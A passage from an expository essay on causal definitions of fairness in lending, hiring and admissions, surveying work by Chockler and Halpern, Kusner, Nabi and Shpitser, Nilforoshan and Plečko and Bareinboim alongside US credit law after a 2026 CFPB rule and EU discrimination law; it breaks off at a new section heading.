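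Chockler and Halpern worry more about a practical version of the problem. Suppose a bank's software uses social media to work out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but the software stores the two as separate entries, so changing the entry for religion leaves the holidays as they were. An auditor who changed only that entry would see no difference in the decision.

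They therefore propose a separate test of information. Among applicants with the same values of the permitted inputs, the forbidden inputs should reveal almost nothing more about the protected attribute. With S for the protected attribute, A for permitted inputs and I for forbidden ones, the condition is

|P(S = s | A = a) − P(S = s | I = i, A = a)| / sd(S) < ε

The regulator chooses the threshold ε, and sd is the standard deviation. In the first loan town, women make up 40% of high-income applicants overall but 73% of those in Riverside. The difference is about 0.65 standard deviations, so neighbourhood fails the test at any sensible threshold.

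The test has to cover combinations of inputs, because a variable that reveals nothing on its own can be informative when combined with another. Chockler and Halpern give the example of pet ownership that is equally common among women and men but is correlated with salary only among men. Knowing both pet ownership and salary helps to identify an applicant's sex. The number of combinations limits the test, since many will contain too few applicants to compare. A bank with better machine-learning tools than the regulator could also find a pattern that the regulator misses.

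### A regulator with access to the software

Chockler and Halpern imagine a regulator who can run a bank's software but does not see all of its workings. The bank must disclose the data it collects and how it turns them into inputs. It may then ask the regulator to allow particular inputs, but must support each request with evidence of business necessity. For instance, a bank might show that without salary as an input, its decisions would be so poor that it would stop lending.

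That condition is necessary, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from Kleinberg and colleagues. A state government hiring budget analysts prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have performed best in the past, but this preference disproportionately excludes African-American applicants. Past performance supports allowing university rank to influence hiring, but Chockler and Halpern would want a strong business case and expect lawsuits over decisions like this one.

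Once the list of allowed inputs is settled, the regulator changes an applicant's sex, recalculates the inputs and resets the allowed ones to their original values. Each applicant's decision must stay the same, whereas Salimi and colleagues' justifiable fairness compares rates across a population. The college with the secret coin would fail this test, because with the coin fixed at heads, a man gets in and a woman does not.

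The regulator also needs to know how the bank calculates its allowed inputs. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, the bank converts all salaries into an internal currency and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. Because salary is allowed, the regulator would hold it fixed, last digit included, and would see no effect of sex. No one would detect the substitution without reading the conversion rule.

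Allowing one more variable can turn a fair system into an unfair one. Suppose that, in a bank's data, every man has a high salary and high impulsivity, and every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. If salary becomes an allowed variable, the regulator must keep a woman's salary low while changing her sex. Her impulsivity then becomes high, and the bank rejects her. The effects of sex through salary and impulsivity had cancelled out, but they no longer do when salary is held fixed, so the regulator can't decide whether to allow each variable separately.

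The regulator can quickly check any real applicant, because there are few protected attributes and each takes few values. Chockler and Halpern suggest checking a large sample of real applicants. Checking every possible applicant would be infeasible, since a system with a thousand yes-or-no inputs has 2^1000 possible cases.

### When no mediator is permitted

Kusner and colleagues take the strictest position on mediators. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with every consequence of that change included. For a person with recorded features x and protected attribute s, and for every other value s′ and decision d,

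P(D_{S←s}(U) = d | X = x, S = s) = P(D_{S←s′}(U) = d | X = x, S = s)

U stands for background factors that nothing in the model causes. To apply the formula to a woman in the loan town, an analyst first infers her background factors from what is known about her. The analyst then sets her sex to male, recalculates her income and neighbourhood from the model's equations, and checks whether the decision changes.

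A simple way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but the town's lender has no such variables. In this respect, counterfactual fairness is an individual-level rule with no variables on the permitted list.

A decision-maker may still use the background factors if it can estimate them. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a place where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than others and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and looks only at colour unfairly overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the calculation corrects the error, because the insurer can then separate the preference for red linked to race from the preference linked to aggression.

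These corrections require the equations behind the arrows as well as the arrows, and Kusner and colleagues call that a strong assumption. If the red-car equation is wrong, the estimate of aggression will be wrong too, and the insurer has no record of aggression to check it against.

### One variable on two paths

Labels on variables fail when the same variable carries an influence that people accept and one they reject. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give the example of a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, and opportunities affect scores in two ways:

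race → opportunities → preparation → score → decision

race → opportunities → score → decision

The upper path runs through real preparation for college, which an admissions committee may consider legitimate. The lower path may reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test. If the committee permits test scores, it also allows the advantage of coaching to affect its decisions, but if it forbids them, it loses its only evidence of preparation.

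Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, attach the labels to paths instead. They define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute on the outcome along certain causal paths, and train a model in which that effect is zero or close to it.

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. A direct effect of race on that decision is clearly unacceptable, but an effect through a mediator might be acceptable if the mediator predicts abuse and staff ought to consider it.

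Let the mediator M be a record of drug use, and suppose half the families in group 1 have one, against a quarter of those in group 0. Staff visit at these invented rates:

| | Drug record | No drug record | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Group 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The direct effect compares two rates for group 0, the actual one and the one that would result if staff treated these families as members of group 1 while their drug records stayed the same:

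E[D(1, M(0))] − E[D(0, M(0))]

D(1, M(0)) is the decision when race is set to 1 and the mediator has the value it would have if race were 0. Its average is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40, so the direct effect is 10 points. The other 10 points of the gap come through drug records, and the hotline has to decide whether to accept that effect. Nabi and colleagues say that such choices generally need input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

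For this calculation, the data must record the mediator and include families from both groups at each of its values. The calculation also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the mediator and the decision. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows a graph in which a hidden common cause makes it impossible to compute even the direct effect. The analyst also has to know the graph. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) describes a method that works when the direction of some arrows is unknown, but the method cannot handle path-specific effects.

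The problem is worse in the admissions example. To isolate the coaching path, the analyst has to imagine one applicant with two levels of opportunity, one that determines her coaching and another that determines her preparation. No applicant has both, so no data show how the two levels are related. A variable like opportunity, which lies at the start of both an accepted and a rejected path, is called a *recanting witness*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in a graph without hidden variables, the effect along a set of paths can be identified from data if and only if there is no such witness.

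Recording hours of coaching would not help, because opportunity would still lie on both paths. This case is one of the best reasons for labelling paths, but nobody can measure the effect along the path. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only calculate upper and lower bounds on that effect, using a method such as the one in *PC-Fairness* (2019).

Even a measurable effect is hard to remove. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real data among those with no forbidden effect. But new applicants come from the real world, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes the difficulty of applying the fair world's model to them.

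In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that setting the effect along the forbidden paths to zero in a small linear model also changed the weight of a variable that nobody had objected to. Different versions of the constraint changed it by different amounts. Tang and colleagues prefer to label individual arrows as objectionable instead of whole paths. Their method fits the model without any fairness constraint and then feeds a reference value through each objectionable arrow, which leaves the other arrows unchanged.

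Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every path "tedious in practice" and think labels on variables cover most relevant cases. That seems right for a lending rule, because a legislature can tell banks not to use neighbourhood but would struggle to write a statute about the part of a test score that comes from coaching.

### Four variables in dispute

The best argument for forbidding the use of zip codes is that housing is segregated by race, so a lender that uses them can reproduce racial differences without asking about race. Their predictive power is a poor defence. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and therefore make more arrests there. Neighbourhood then predicts arrests even if residents everywhere break the law equally often.

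The best argument for permitting zip code comes from *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, which describes a town that depends on a single factory. If the factory is about to close, residents are more likely to default than their present wealth suggests, and a lender could infer this from zip code. But the lender could use forecasts of local employment instead, which would be more informative about the risk and probably less informative about race.

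**Standardized test scores.** A college that permits test scores can argue that they are often the easiest evidence of preparation to compare across applicants, and that ignoring them could hurt well-prepared students from unknown schools. But students from richer families can pay for coaching and take the test repeatedly. The case for permitting scores is stronger if the college also knows what opportunities each applicant had, because it can then judge preparation more accurately from the same score. However, it would then be treating equal scores differently, which some applicants will call unfair.

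**Gaps in employment.** An employer may reasonably worry that someone who has been away for five years has lost touch with a fast-changing job. But women more often leave work to look after children, so a penalty for gaps falls mainly on them. A gap can also result from earlier discrimination. In one of Kusner and colleagues' graphs, whether someone has a job depends both on their qualifications and on whether the person hiring was prejudiced. An employer who penalises the gap then passes on the effect of that prejudice. Counterfactual fairness would allow a decision to use qualifications but not employment status. A skills test comes close to using qualifications alone, and it lets the employer check for lost skills without knowing why the applicant was away.

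**Occupation.** A lender can argue that a permanent teacher is a safer risk than a seasonal worker with the same income because the teacher's income is steadier, and that this has nothing to do with sex. However, many occupations employ mostly women or mostly men, so occupation usually reveals sex even when income is known and would often fail Chockler and Halpern's information test. The lender's argument supports using the stability of earnings, which the lender could measure from several years of pay, but not a separate score for each job title. The balance is different in hiring, because previous work as a nurse is plainly relevant to a nursing post. A variable's label therefore depends on the decision, and a regulator can't simply copy it from one list to another.

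In three of these cases, the argument for permitting the variable actually supports using a more specific factor that the variable stands for. If an institution can measure that factor directly, the case for using the variable is much weaker. The difficult cases are those, like test scores, in which nobody can measure the factor directly.

### Estimating what the disputed variable stands for

LatentPre, the system in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, is meant for these cases. It treats the disputed variable as forbidden and deletes its arrow to the label. It adds a hidden factor with arrows to both the disputed variable and the label, and draws no arrow from the protected attribute to this factor. The factor is supposed to represent local economic conditions when the disputed variable is zip code, and resilience when it is test scores, on the theory that a student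 from a poor family who scores well has overcome more.

The data don't record the hidden factor, so the algorithm must infer it from its effects. It divides the forbidden variables that directly affect the label into two groups and removes the links between the groups. Each group and the label then give separate evidence about the factor, which is enough to determine its effects in almost all cases if the factor has few enough possible values. The algorithm alternates between guessing the factor's value for each record and re-estimating the probabilities until the results settle. It then generates the new data and leaves the factor out.

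To imitate disputes, the experiments randomly reclassified useful permitted or neutral variables as forbidden: one in *Adult*, one in COMPAS and six in a larger census dataset. LatentPre reduced average discrimination by 80%, 46% and 77% respectively, while predictive performance fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2%. In the larger census dataset, its predictive performance was on average 2.2% better than the best competing method's. These results show that the system can recover useful information, but random reclassification is an easier test than a real dispute. A variable such as zip code is controversial because its useful information is hard to separate from race.

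The method assumes that this separation is possible. If factories close more often in mostly Black towns, local economic conditions are not independent of race, and a factor that is independent of race must represent something else. In the experiments, the estimated factor showed no detectable dependence on sex or race. However, the model imposed that independence from the start, so the result shows that the algorithm enforced the constraint, but it is not evidence about real economic conditions or resilience.

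Leaving the factor out of the finished data also lets a model trained on those data use the forbidden variables as clues to the missing factor. The data then fail Salimi and colleagues' test, which requires the label to be independent of the forbidden variables among people with the same permitted variables. In the scholarship example, a high score is stronger evidence of resilience in a poor student than in a rich one. A model would therefore be more accurate if it used each student's socioeconomic status, which is the protected attribute in that example.

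### The cost of causal fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues object that the whole approach makes everyone worse off. They proved that, for almost every population, a policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning there is another policy, with no more places to give out, that every stakeholder in a certain class would prefer.

The members of this class may disagree about diversity, but they must agree on two things: which applicants are worth admitting at all, and how applicants of the same race rank against one another. In the admissions example, each stakeholder values an applicant by

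chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group)

The weight λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduation and larger for someone who also wants a diverse college.

The theorem also requires that the values stakeholders place on applicants vary continuously, with no large group tied at the same value. The values applicants would have if their race were different must vary in the same way, and no fixed formula may convert one value into the other. Fairness must also hold separately within at least two categories of applicants. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are so rare that a small random change to the population would almost surely remove them.

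Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only race and test scores. They barred race from influencing admission through opportunities and scores, except where that influence passed through preparation. The best policy that met this requirement was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

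Path-specific fairness, applied to applicants with the same race and score, requires their chance of admission to equal the average chance across the scores they might have had if their race had been different along the forbidden path. For the applicants with the highest chance, this is possible only if every chance in the average is equally high. If any score is possible under the changed race, every applicant of the other race must therefore have that same highest chance. Applying the requirement to everyone else gives them that chance too, which makes admission a lottery.

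If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by score. If changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same number of points, however, the college could satisfy the requirement without a lottery by setting cut-offs that differ by that number. Nabi and Shpitser's version also avoids the lottery, because it does not require fairness for each combination of race and score. Nilforoshan and colleagues still expect its policies to be dominated in most cases.

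How much this damages a rule with permitted variables depends on which variables it permits. The college had to hold a lottery because its only input other than race lay on a forbidden path. If the rule permitted test scores outright, the college could rank applicants by score.

The most direct reply to the theorem is that a rule against discrimination may be binding whatever its consequences. American employment law already works this way for intentional discrimination, which an employer cannot excuse by business necessity. The theorem covers only stakeholders who care solely about who is admitted, so it leaves out anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision. Such a person could prefer the fair policy even if it led to fewer graduates and less diversity. The policies that the theorem's stakeholders prefer also generally use race, either to predict graduation or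 to set separate cut-offs, and a ban on disparate treatment may rule them out.

This reply is convincing when the rule's purpose is to keep race out of decisions, but much weaker when its purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. A legislature that restricts the use of test scores so that more students from that group will graduate has a reason to change the rule if another policy would admit more of them and produce more graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues would have the legislature choose policies by their expected results, including diversity. They acknowledge that this is difficult too, because someone has to estimate the effects of admission and find out how much people value each outcome.

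## What the law settles and what it leaves open

A legislature can choose the permitted variables freely, but a lender or employer has to start from existing law, which already settles some of the choices. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) translates the main legal doctrines into features of a graph. Disparate treatment corresponds to a direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, S → D. Disparate impact corresponds to the indirect routes, which in the first loan town are S → M → D through income and S → N → D through neighbourhood. Business necessity determines which indirect routes an institution may keep, so it serves the same purpose as the list of permitted variables.

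Causal graphs match the law most closely on disparate treatment. One legal test is whether a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have received the same decision. This nearly defines the arrow S → D, which means that changing only a person's sex would change the decision. Binkyte and colleagues hold that an effect along this arrow can never be justified. But credit law makes an exception for age. Under the CFPB's rules, a statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age as long as being elderly doesn't count against the applicant. An arrow from age to the decision can represent this permission but not its condition.

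Disparate impact fits less well, because the legal question is whether a practice burdens one group more than others, whatever the reason. Accent, for example, may be correlated with religion without being an effect of it. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore have a third category, *spurious* effects, for differences that arise from common causes and similar associations. The loan town has no spurious effects, since every difference between its men and women comes through income or neighbourhood.

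The business necessity defense is narrower in court than on a graph, because it defends one particular practice at a time. No statute gives a complete list of permitted mediators.

### The business necessity set

A later paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023), gave the list a formal role. The analyst writes down every route from the protected attribute to the prediction and marks each one 1 if the law accepts it and 0 if it does not. The routes marked 1 form the *business necessity set*. In the loan town, if the rule permits income and forbids neighbourhood, the analyst marks the income route 1 and the neighbourhood route 0.

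Earlier work on path-specific effects required the effect along a forbidden route to be zero and set no limit on a permitted one. Plečko and Bareinboim add a limit. Write R for repayment and R̂ for the lender's prediction of it. Then, for each route:

- if the route is forbidden, effect of S on R̂ along the route = 0
- if the route is permitted, effect of S on R̂ along the route = effect of S on R along the same route

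A permitted route may therefore carry as much of a difference into the prediction as it carries into real life, and no more.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect two measures of fairness. *Statistical parity* requires predictions to be independent of sex. *Predictive parity* requires that men and women with the same score repay their loans at the same rate. No predictor can satisfy both unless repayment is unrelated to sex.

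Suppose a lender in the town gives high earners a score of 0.9 and low earners a score of 0.6, their true chances of repaying. Men and women with the same score repay equally often, so predictive parity holds. But the average score is 0.78 for men and 0.72 for women, so statistical parity fails. Plečko and Bareinboim place the two measures at opposite ends of a range, with statistical parity resulting from an empty business necessity set and predictive parity from a set that includes every route. On this view, people who disagree about the measures are disagreeing about which routes to accept. This makes the disagreement clearer but no easier to settle, because people can still dispute whether the routes through zip codes and test scores belong in the set.

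### How much income may count

On the loan graph, a high income raises the chance of repayment by 30 points, from 60% to 90%. The share of people with high incomes is 20 points larger among men than among women. This income difference therefore raises men's repayment rate by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. But it accounts for 12 points of the gap in approvals, so income counts for twice as much in the lender's decisions as in repayment. The rule on parents would allow this, because it doesn't set how much weight each parent gets.

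The limit is harder to apply to decisions than to predictions. Here are three lenders who look only at income, each making 900 loans to the town's 2,000 applicants:

| High earners approved | Low earners approved | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 54% | 36% | 18 points | 810 |
| 75% | 15% | 51% | 39% | 12 points | 765 |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 42% | 6 points | 720 |

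Only the lender in the last row keeps the gap in approvals to 6 points. It does this by turning away 400 high earners while lending to 300 low earners, and it has 180 defaults, compared with 90 for the lender in the first row. The lender in the first row might be using perfectly accurate scores of 0.9 and 0.6, which meet the limit exactly, but the gap grows when it turns those scores into approvals. It therefore seems more sensible to apply the limit to the scores, where a lender whose model exaggerates the importance of income would breach it, and to judge the cut-off separately.

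Plečko and Bareinboim tried their procedure on COMPAS, the scores that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. They imagined a court that allows differences due to age and gender, but not a direct effect of race or an effect of race through criminal record and current charge. The direct effect was 6 percentage points in the predictions and about zero in actual reoffending. The effect through record and charge was 7.7 points in the predictions and 5.1 in actual reoffending. Under the imagined court's rules, both effects should have been zero in the predictions, so Plečko and Bareinboim concluded that the predictions violated the legal doctrines.

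That conclusion depends on the imagined court, and they acknowledge that they chose the set arbitrarily. If a court accepted criminal record as a permitted route, the relevant comparison would be 7.7 points against 5.1. The predictions might then exaggerate the effect of record, but the evidence for this is weaker because the estimates have margins of 1.5 and 1.2 points.

The limit also depends on an accurate record of the true outcome. Uneven policing, for example, would distort recorded reoffending, and a predictor could reproduce that distortion without exceeding the limit. The calculation assumes that no hidden factor, such as inherited wealth in lending, affects both the mediators and the outcome.

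### Intent, alternatives and causation

Suppose two lenders each lower Riverside's approval rate by ten points. One chose the penalty to keep women out, and the other inherited it from an old spreadsheet. Their graphs have the same arrows and their data show the same approval rates, but only the first lender intended to discriminate.

Intent concerns why a lender has a certain rule, but the rule is fixed in a graph of applicants. An analyst could represent intent in a second graph, of lenders, with an arrow from the share of women in a neighbourhood to the penalty a lender sets there. Testing that arrow would require data on many lenders or access to one lender's emails.

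The graph also omits the rules the lender could have adopted but didn't. Under the official commentary on American credit rules before July 2026, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by means with a less disparate effect. The town's lender would have struggled to pass that test. It makes 900 loans, of which about 767 are repaid, with a gap of 18 points between men and women. If it ignored neighbourhood and lent like the second lender in the table, it could make the same number of loans, have 765 repaid and reduce the gap to 12 points.

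The graph helps in that comparison, because deleting N → D suggests the better alternative. But it cannot help a regulator choose among the three lenders in the table, whose graphs all have M → D as the only arrow into the decision. Moving from the first row to the second would narrow the gap by 6 points but add 45 defaults. Whether the second lender meets the business need "as well" as the first depends on how many defaults a lender must tolerate. The best alternative may also use information missing from the graph, such as a record of rent payments.

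Courts also distinguish between kinds of causation that look the same on a graph. If an employer takes ten points off women's test scores and then hires everyone with at least 60, a woman who scored 75 still gets the job. One who scored 65 loses it because of her sex, and one who scored 40 would not have got it anyway. The same arrow, S → D, represents the employer's treatment of all three.

Under a *but-for* test, a claimant must show that the decision would have been different without the discrimination, so only the woman who scored 65 would win. The Supreme Court applied this test to age discrimination at work in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). Under Title VII's motivating-factor test, the woman who scored 40 could also win, but the employer could avoid paying her damages by proving that it would have rejected her anyway. A court needs each woman's score and the employer's cut-off,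 as well as the graph, to tell these women apart.

In a disparate impact case, the claimant alleges that a practice causes a gap between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the claimant must show a strong causal connection between the two. In the town, a claimant could show that abolishing the neighbourhood penalty would narrow the gap from 18 points to 12.

### American credit law since July 2026

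The CFPB's April 2026 rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed most federal restrictions on indirect routes in lending. It amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and deleted the test of business need and less disparate means. Under the new commentary, lenders may use neutral criteria unless these "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

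Under that exception, the lender who penalises Riverside to keep women out still breaks the rule, while the one with the old spreadsheet does not. The word "applied" presumably also covers a lender that inherits the penalty innocently and later keeps it to exclude women. Lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the question to the courts.

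ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other grounds. The Fair Housing Act also forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase the Supreme Court read in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) as referring to effects. Because ECOA has no such phrase, the CFPB argues that ECOA covers only disparate treatment.

Opponents reasonably reply that, in the same case, the Supreme Court found that another section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, although that section has no such phrase either. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless effects alone could create liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB considers the report too weak to outweigh the text.

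The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The law firm Husch Blackwell warned lenders in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims because courts, not the CFPB, ultimately decide what ECOA means. Mortgage lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.

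Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule. The first, which includes the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. These plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal news site Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The case is expected to reach the Supreme Court eventually, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, according to the site. The second group, the National Urban League and an association of community developers, sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer reported.

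The rule also tightened the ban on direct effects. For-profit lenders could previously make race or sex a condition of eligibility for special credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise have trouble borrowing. The rule now bars them from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way, so the arrow S → D is forbidden to them even when it is meant to help women.

The CFPB has a related objection to disparate impact itself. It fears that lenders liable for unequal results will choose their policies with race and sex in mind, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. In the graph of lenders, this influence is an arrow from the make-up of a group to the lender's choice of rule, the same arrow as in the intentional proxy case. A lender that drops its neighbourhood penalty because the penalty hurts women has taken sex into account when choosing its rule, though it treats no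 individual applicant differently because of sex.

The town's lender can narrow the gap without favouring women, by dropping a variable that has no effect on repayment, and this weakens the objection. Several lenders' groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the make-up of their applicants to check their own results. The CFPB replied that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Husch Blackwell read the rule as a signal that lenders can continue, and advised them to keep monitoring.

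The change in lending is part of a wider federal policy. An April 2025 executive order called for eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints, the Associated Press reported. Neither step changed Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court themselves.

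Many states have taken the opposite position. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that civil rights law forbids both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact, including when a less harmful option was available, and that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes. They created no new obligations, but told lenders in those states, which include California, New York and Illinois, to expect enforcement.

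### The same arrows under three laws

The loan town's descriptive graph is the same wherever the town is, but the labels on its arrows vary by jurisdiction. The table assumes an ordinary consumer loan and leaves out narrow exceptions.

| Arrow | Federal Regulation B since July 2026 | State law with a disparate impact rule | EU law on goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → D (absent in the town) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
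| M → D | Permitted unless an intentional proxy | Permitted if justified | Permitted if justified |
| N → D | Permitted unless an intentional proxy | Forbidden, because nothing justifies it | Forbidden, because nothing justifies it |
| S → M, S → N, M → R | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Regulation B now treats income and neighbourhood alike. A policy graph that keeps M → D but drops N → D is therefore stricter than the federal rule on consumer loans. An institution that adopts such a graph is following state law, European law or its own policy. For a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act would make the federal column resemble the state column.

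"Permitted if justified" leaves much uncertain. The state attorneys general say that justification depends on context. Under the EU directive, predicting repayment is clearly a legitimate aim, and income helps predict it, so some use of income should be permitted. It is less clear that a lender *needs* to approve 90% of high earners and no low earners, and the lenders with narrower gaps in approval rates would be the obvious evidence that it doesn't.

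In *CHEZ* (2015), the European Court of Justice considered a company that treated customers differently by neighbourhood. The Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at an accessible height elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. Intent therefore affects the classification in Europe too, but a company that did not intend to discriminate must still justify the effect, which a lender under Regulation B no longer has to do.

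Binkyte and colleagues observe that European procedure treats causation as a question of fact, and that claimants can hardly prove it without knowing how a system combines its variables. They suggest that experts identify the graph and then help sort its mediators into those that justify a disparity and those that do not. Experts are well suited to identifying the graph, but sorting the mediators is partly a legal judgement, because someone has to decide whether the institution's aim is legitimate and whether its means are necessary. For example, an expert can tell a court how much accuracy a lender would lose if it stopped using applicants' income, but the court has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

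### How many variables the law names

A lender may use several hundred inputs. The closest check of whether statutes mention most of them is *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025), which compares the inputs of published prediction models with the text of 13 European and American laws. Those laws concern privacy and data, not discrimination, and include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the American health privacy law HIPAA.

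Veskoukis and Kalles collected studies that used decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. A language model extracted 1,749 distinct inputs from the abstracts of 596 studies and sorted them into categories such as health, financial and behavioural data. About a third, 598, fell into the category "other". The program then paired each input with every law that had a passage on the same category. It classified the input as covered by the law in 2,713 of the 9,256 pairs, with high confidence in 2,329. A human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 records and found errors at each stage, so Veskoukis and Kalles lowered the high-confidence count to an estimated 967.

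The study counted a pair as covered if the law mentioned either the exact input or its whole category, and it did not count the two separately, so these figures do not show how many variables the statutes name. A law on "health information" would cover blood pressure without mentioning it. Coverage also does not mean prohibition. American privacy law regulates income as financial data, yet hardly anyone thinks a lender should ignore it. The study does show how heavily these laws rely on broad categories, which leaves someone else to decide where each variable belongs.

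Credit discrimination law specifies even less. ECOA lists nine grounds on which lenders may not discriminate: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Regulation B otherwise lets a lender consider any information it obtains, so long as it does not use the information to discriminate on one of those grounds. This is close to Kilbertus and colleagues' benevolent default. The rule on parents is sceptical, so an institution that adopts it has to classify every variable the statute does not mention.

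Income from public assistance is a protected ground under ECOA, so a lender may not refuse a loan because an applicant's income comes from benefits, though it may generally consider the amount. The loan graph has a single node for income. To represent ECOA properly, an analyst would have to split that node into the amount, which may have an arrow into the decision, and the source, which generally may not.

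## What an arrow from a protected attribute means

In the loan graph, the arrow S → M means that changing an applicant's sex would change her income. But it is unclear whether that means changing her body, the sex on her birth certificate, what employers believe when they meet her, or everything people in the town expect of a woman. These changes could affect her income in different ways, and some critics think none of them gives the arrow a sensible meaning.

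An older, practical objection starts from the view of the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin that there is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can change a driver's race at the moment a police officer stops her car. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, replies that people can work around this limit, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did in a 1984 television sketch when he put on white make-up and went about New York as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann's own objection is that nobody can change only a person's race, even in imagination, because race shapes so much of what the person is and how others see her.

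### The objection step by step

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turned this objection against causal graphs. For sex, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each cause and effect in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle alter while the others carried on as before. This assumption is called *modularity*.
2. Sex, in the sense that matters for discrimination, is a social category. It consists partly of social patterns, such as which subjects women study and which careers people think suit them.
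3. Causal graphs show these same patterns as effects of sex.
4. Nobody can alter what a category consists of and leave the category as it was. The patterns therefore cannot stay fixed while sex changes, and the arrows from sex to them do not represent separate mechanisms.

The second step is the controversial one, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it with the example of religion. Believing in the resurrection is part of what being Catholic is, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule, so neither the belief nor being Catholic causes the other. They call this relation *constitutive*. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. In the same way, they argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society,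 and that the Berkeley graph therefore should not separate sex from choice of department.

A defender of the graph could say that its node stands only for a bodily trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond with the example of attached earlobes. A college that rejected people for their earlobes would be acting irrationally, but it would not be committing the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because earlobes make no difference to the rest of anyone's life. This explains well why the law protects sex, but it doesn't follow that the node has to contain the reasons for the protection. A trait's social history can be a legislature's reason for forbidding lenders to respond to it, while the graph records only whether a lender did.

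The fourth step is also stronger for some arrows than for others. In the first loan town, S → N exists because a housing co-operative admits only women. If the co-operative began to admit men, the meaning of "woman" would hardly change. Income is a harder case, because women's lower earnings may reflect expectations about childcare and suitable work, which are plausibly part of the category itself.

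Modularity also matters for the earlier calculation that giving the women the men's incomes would raise their approval rate by 12 points. That figure assumes the lender would keep deciding the same way. A fixed formula would, but a loan officer used to women earning less might judge them differently once they earned as much as men.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

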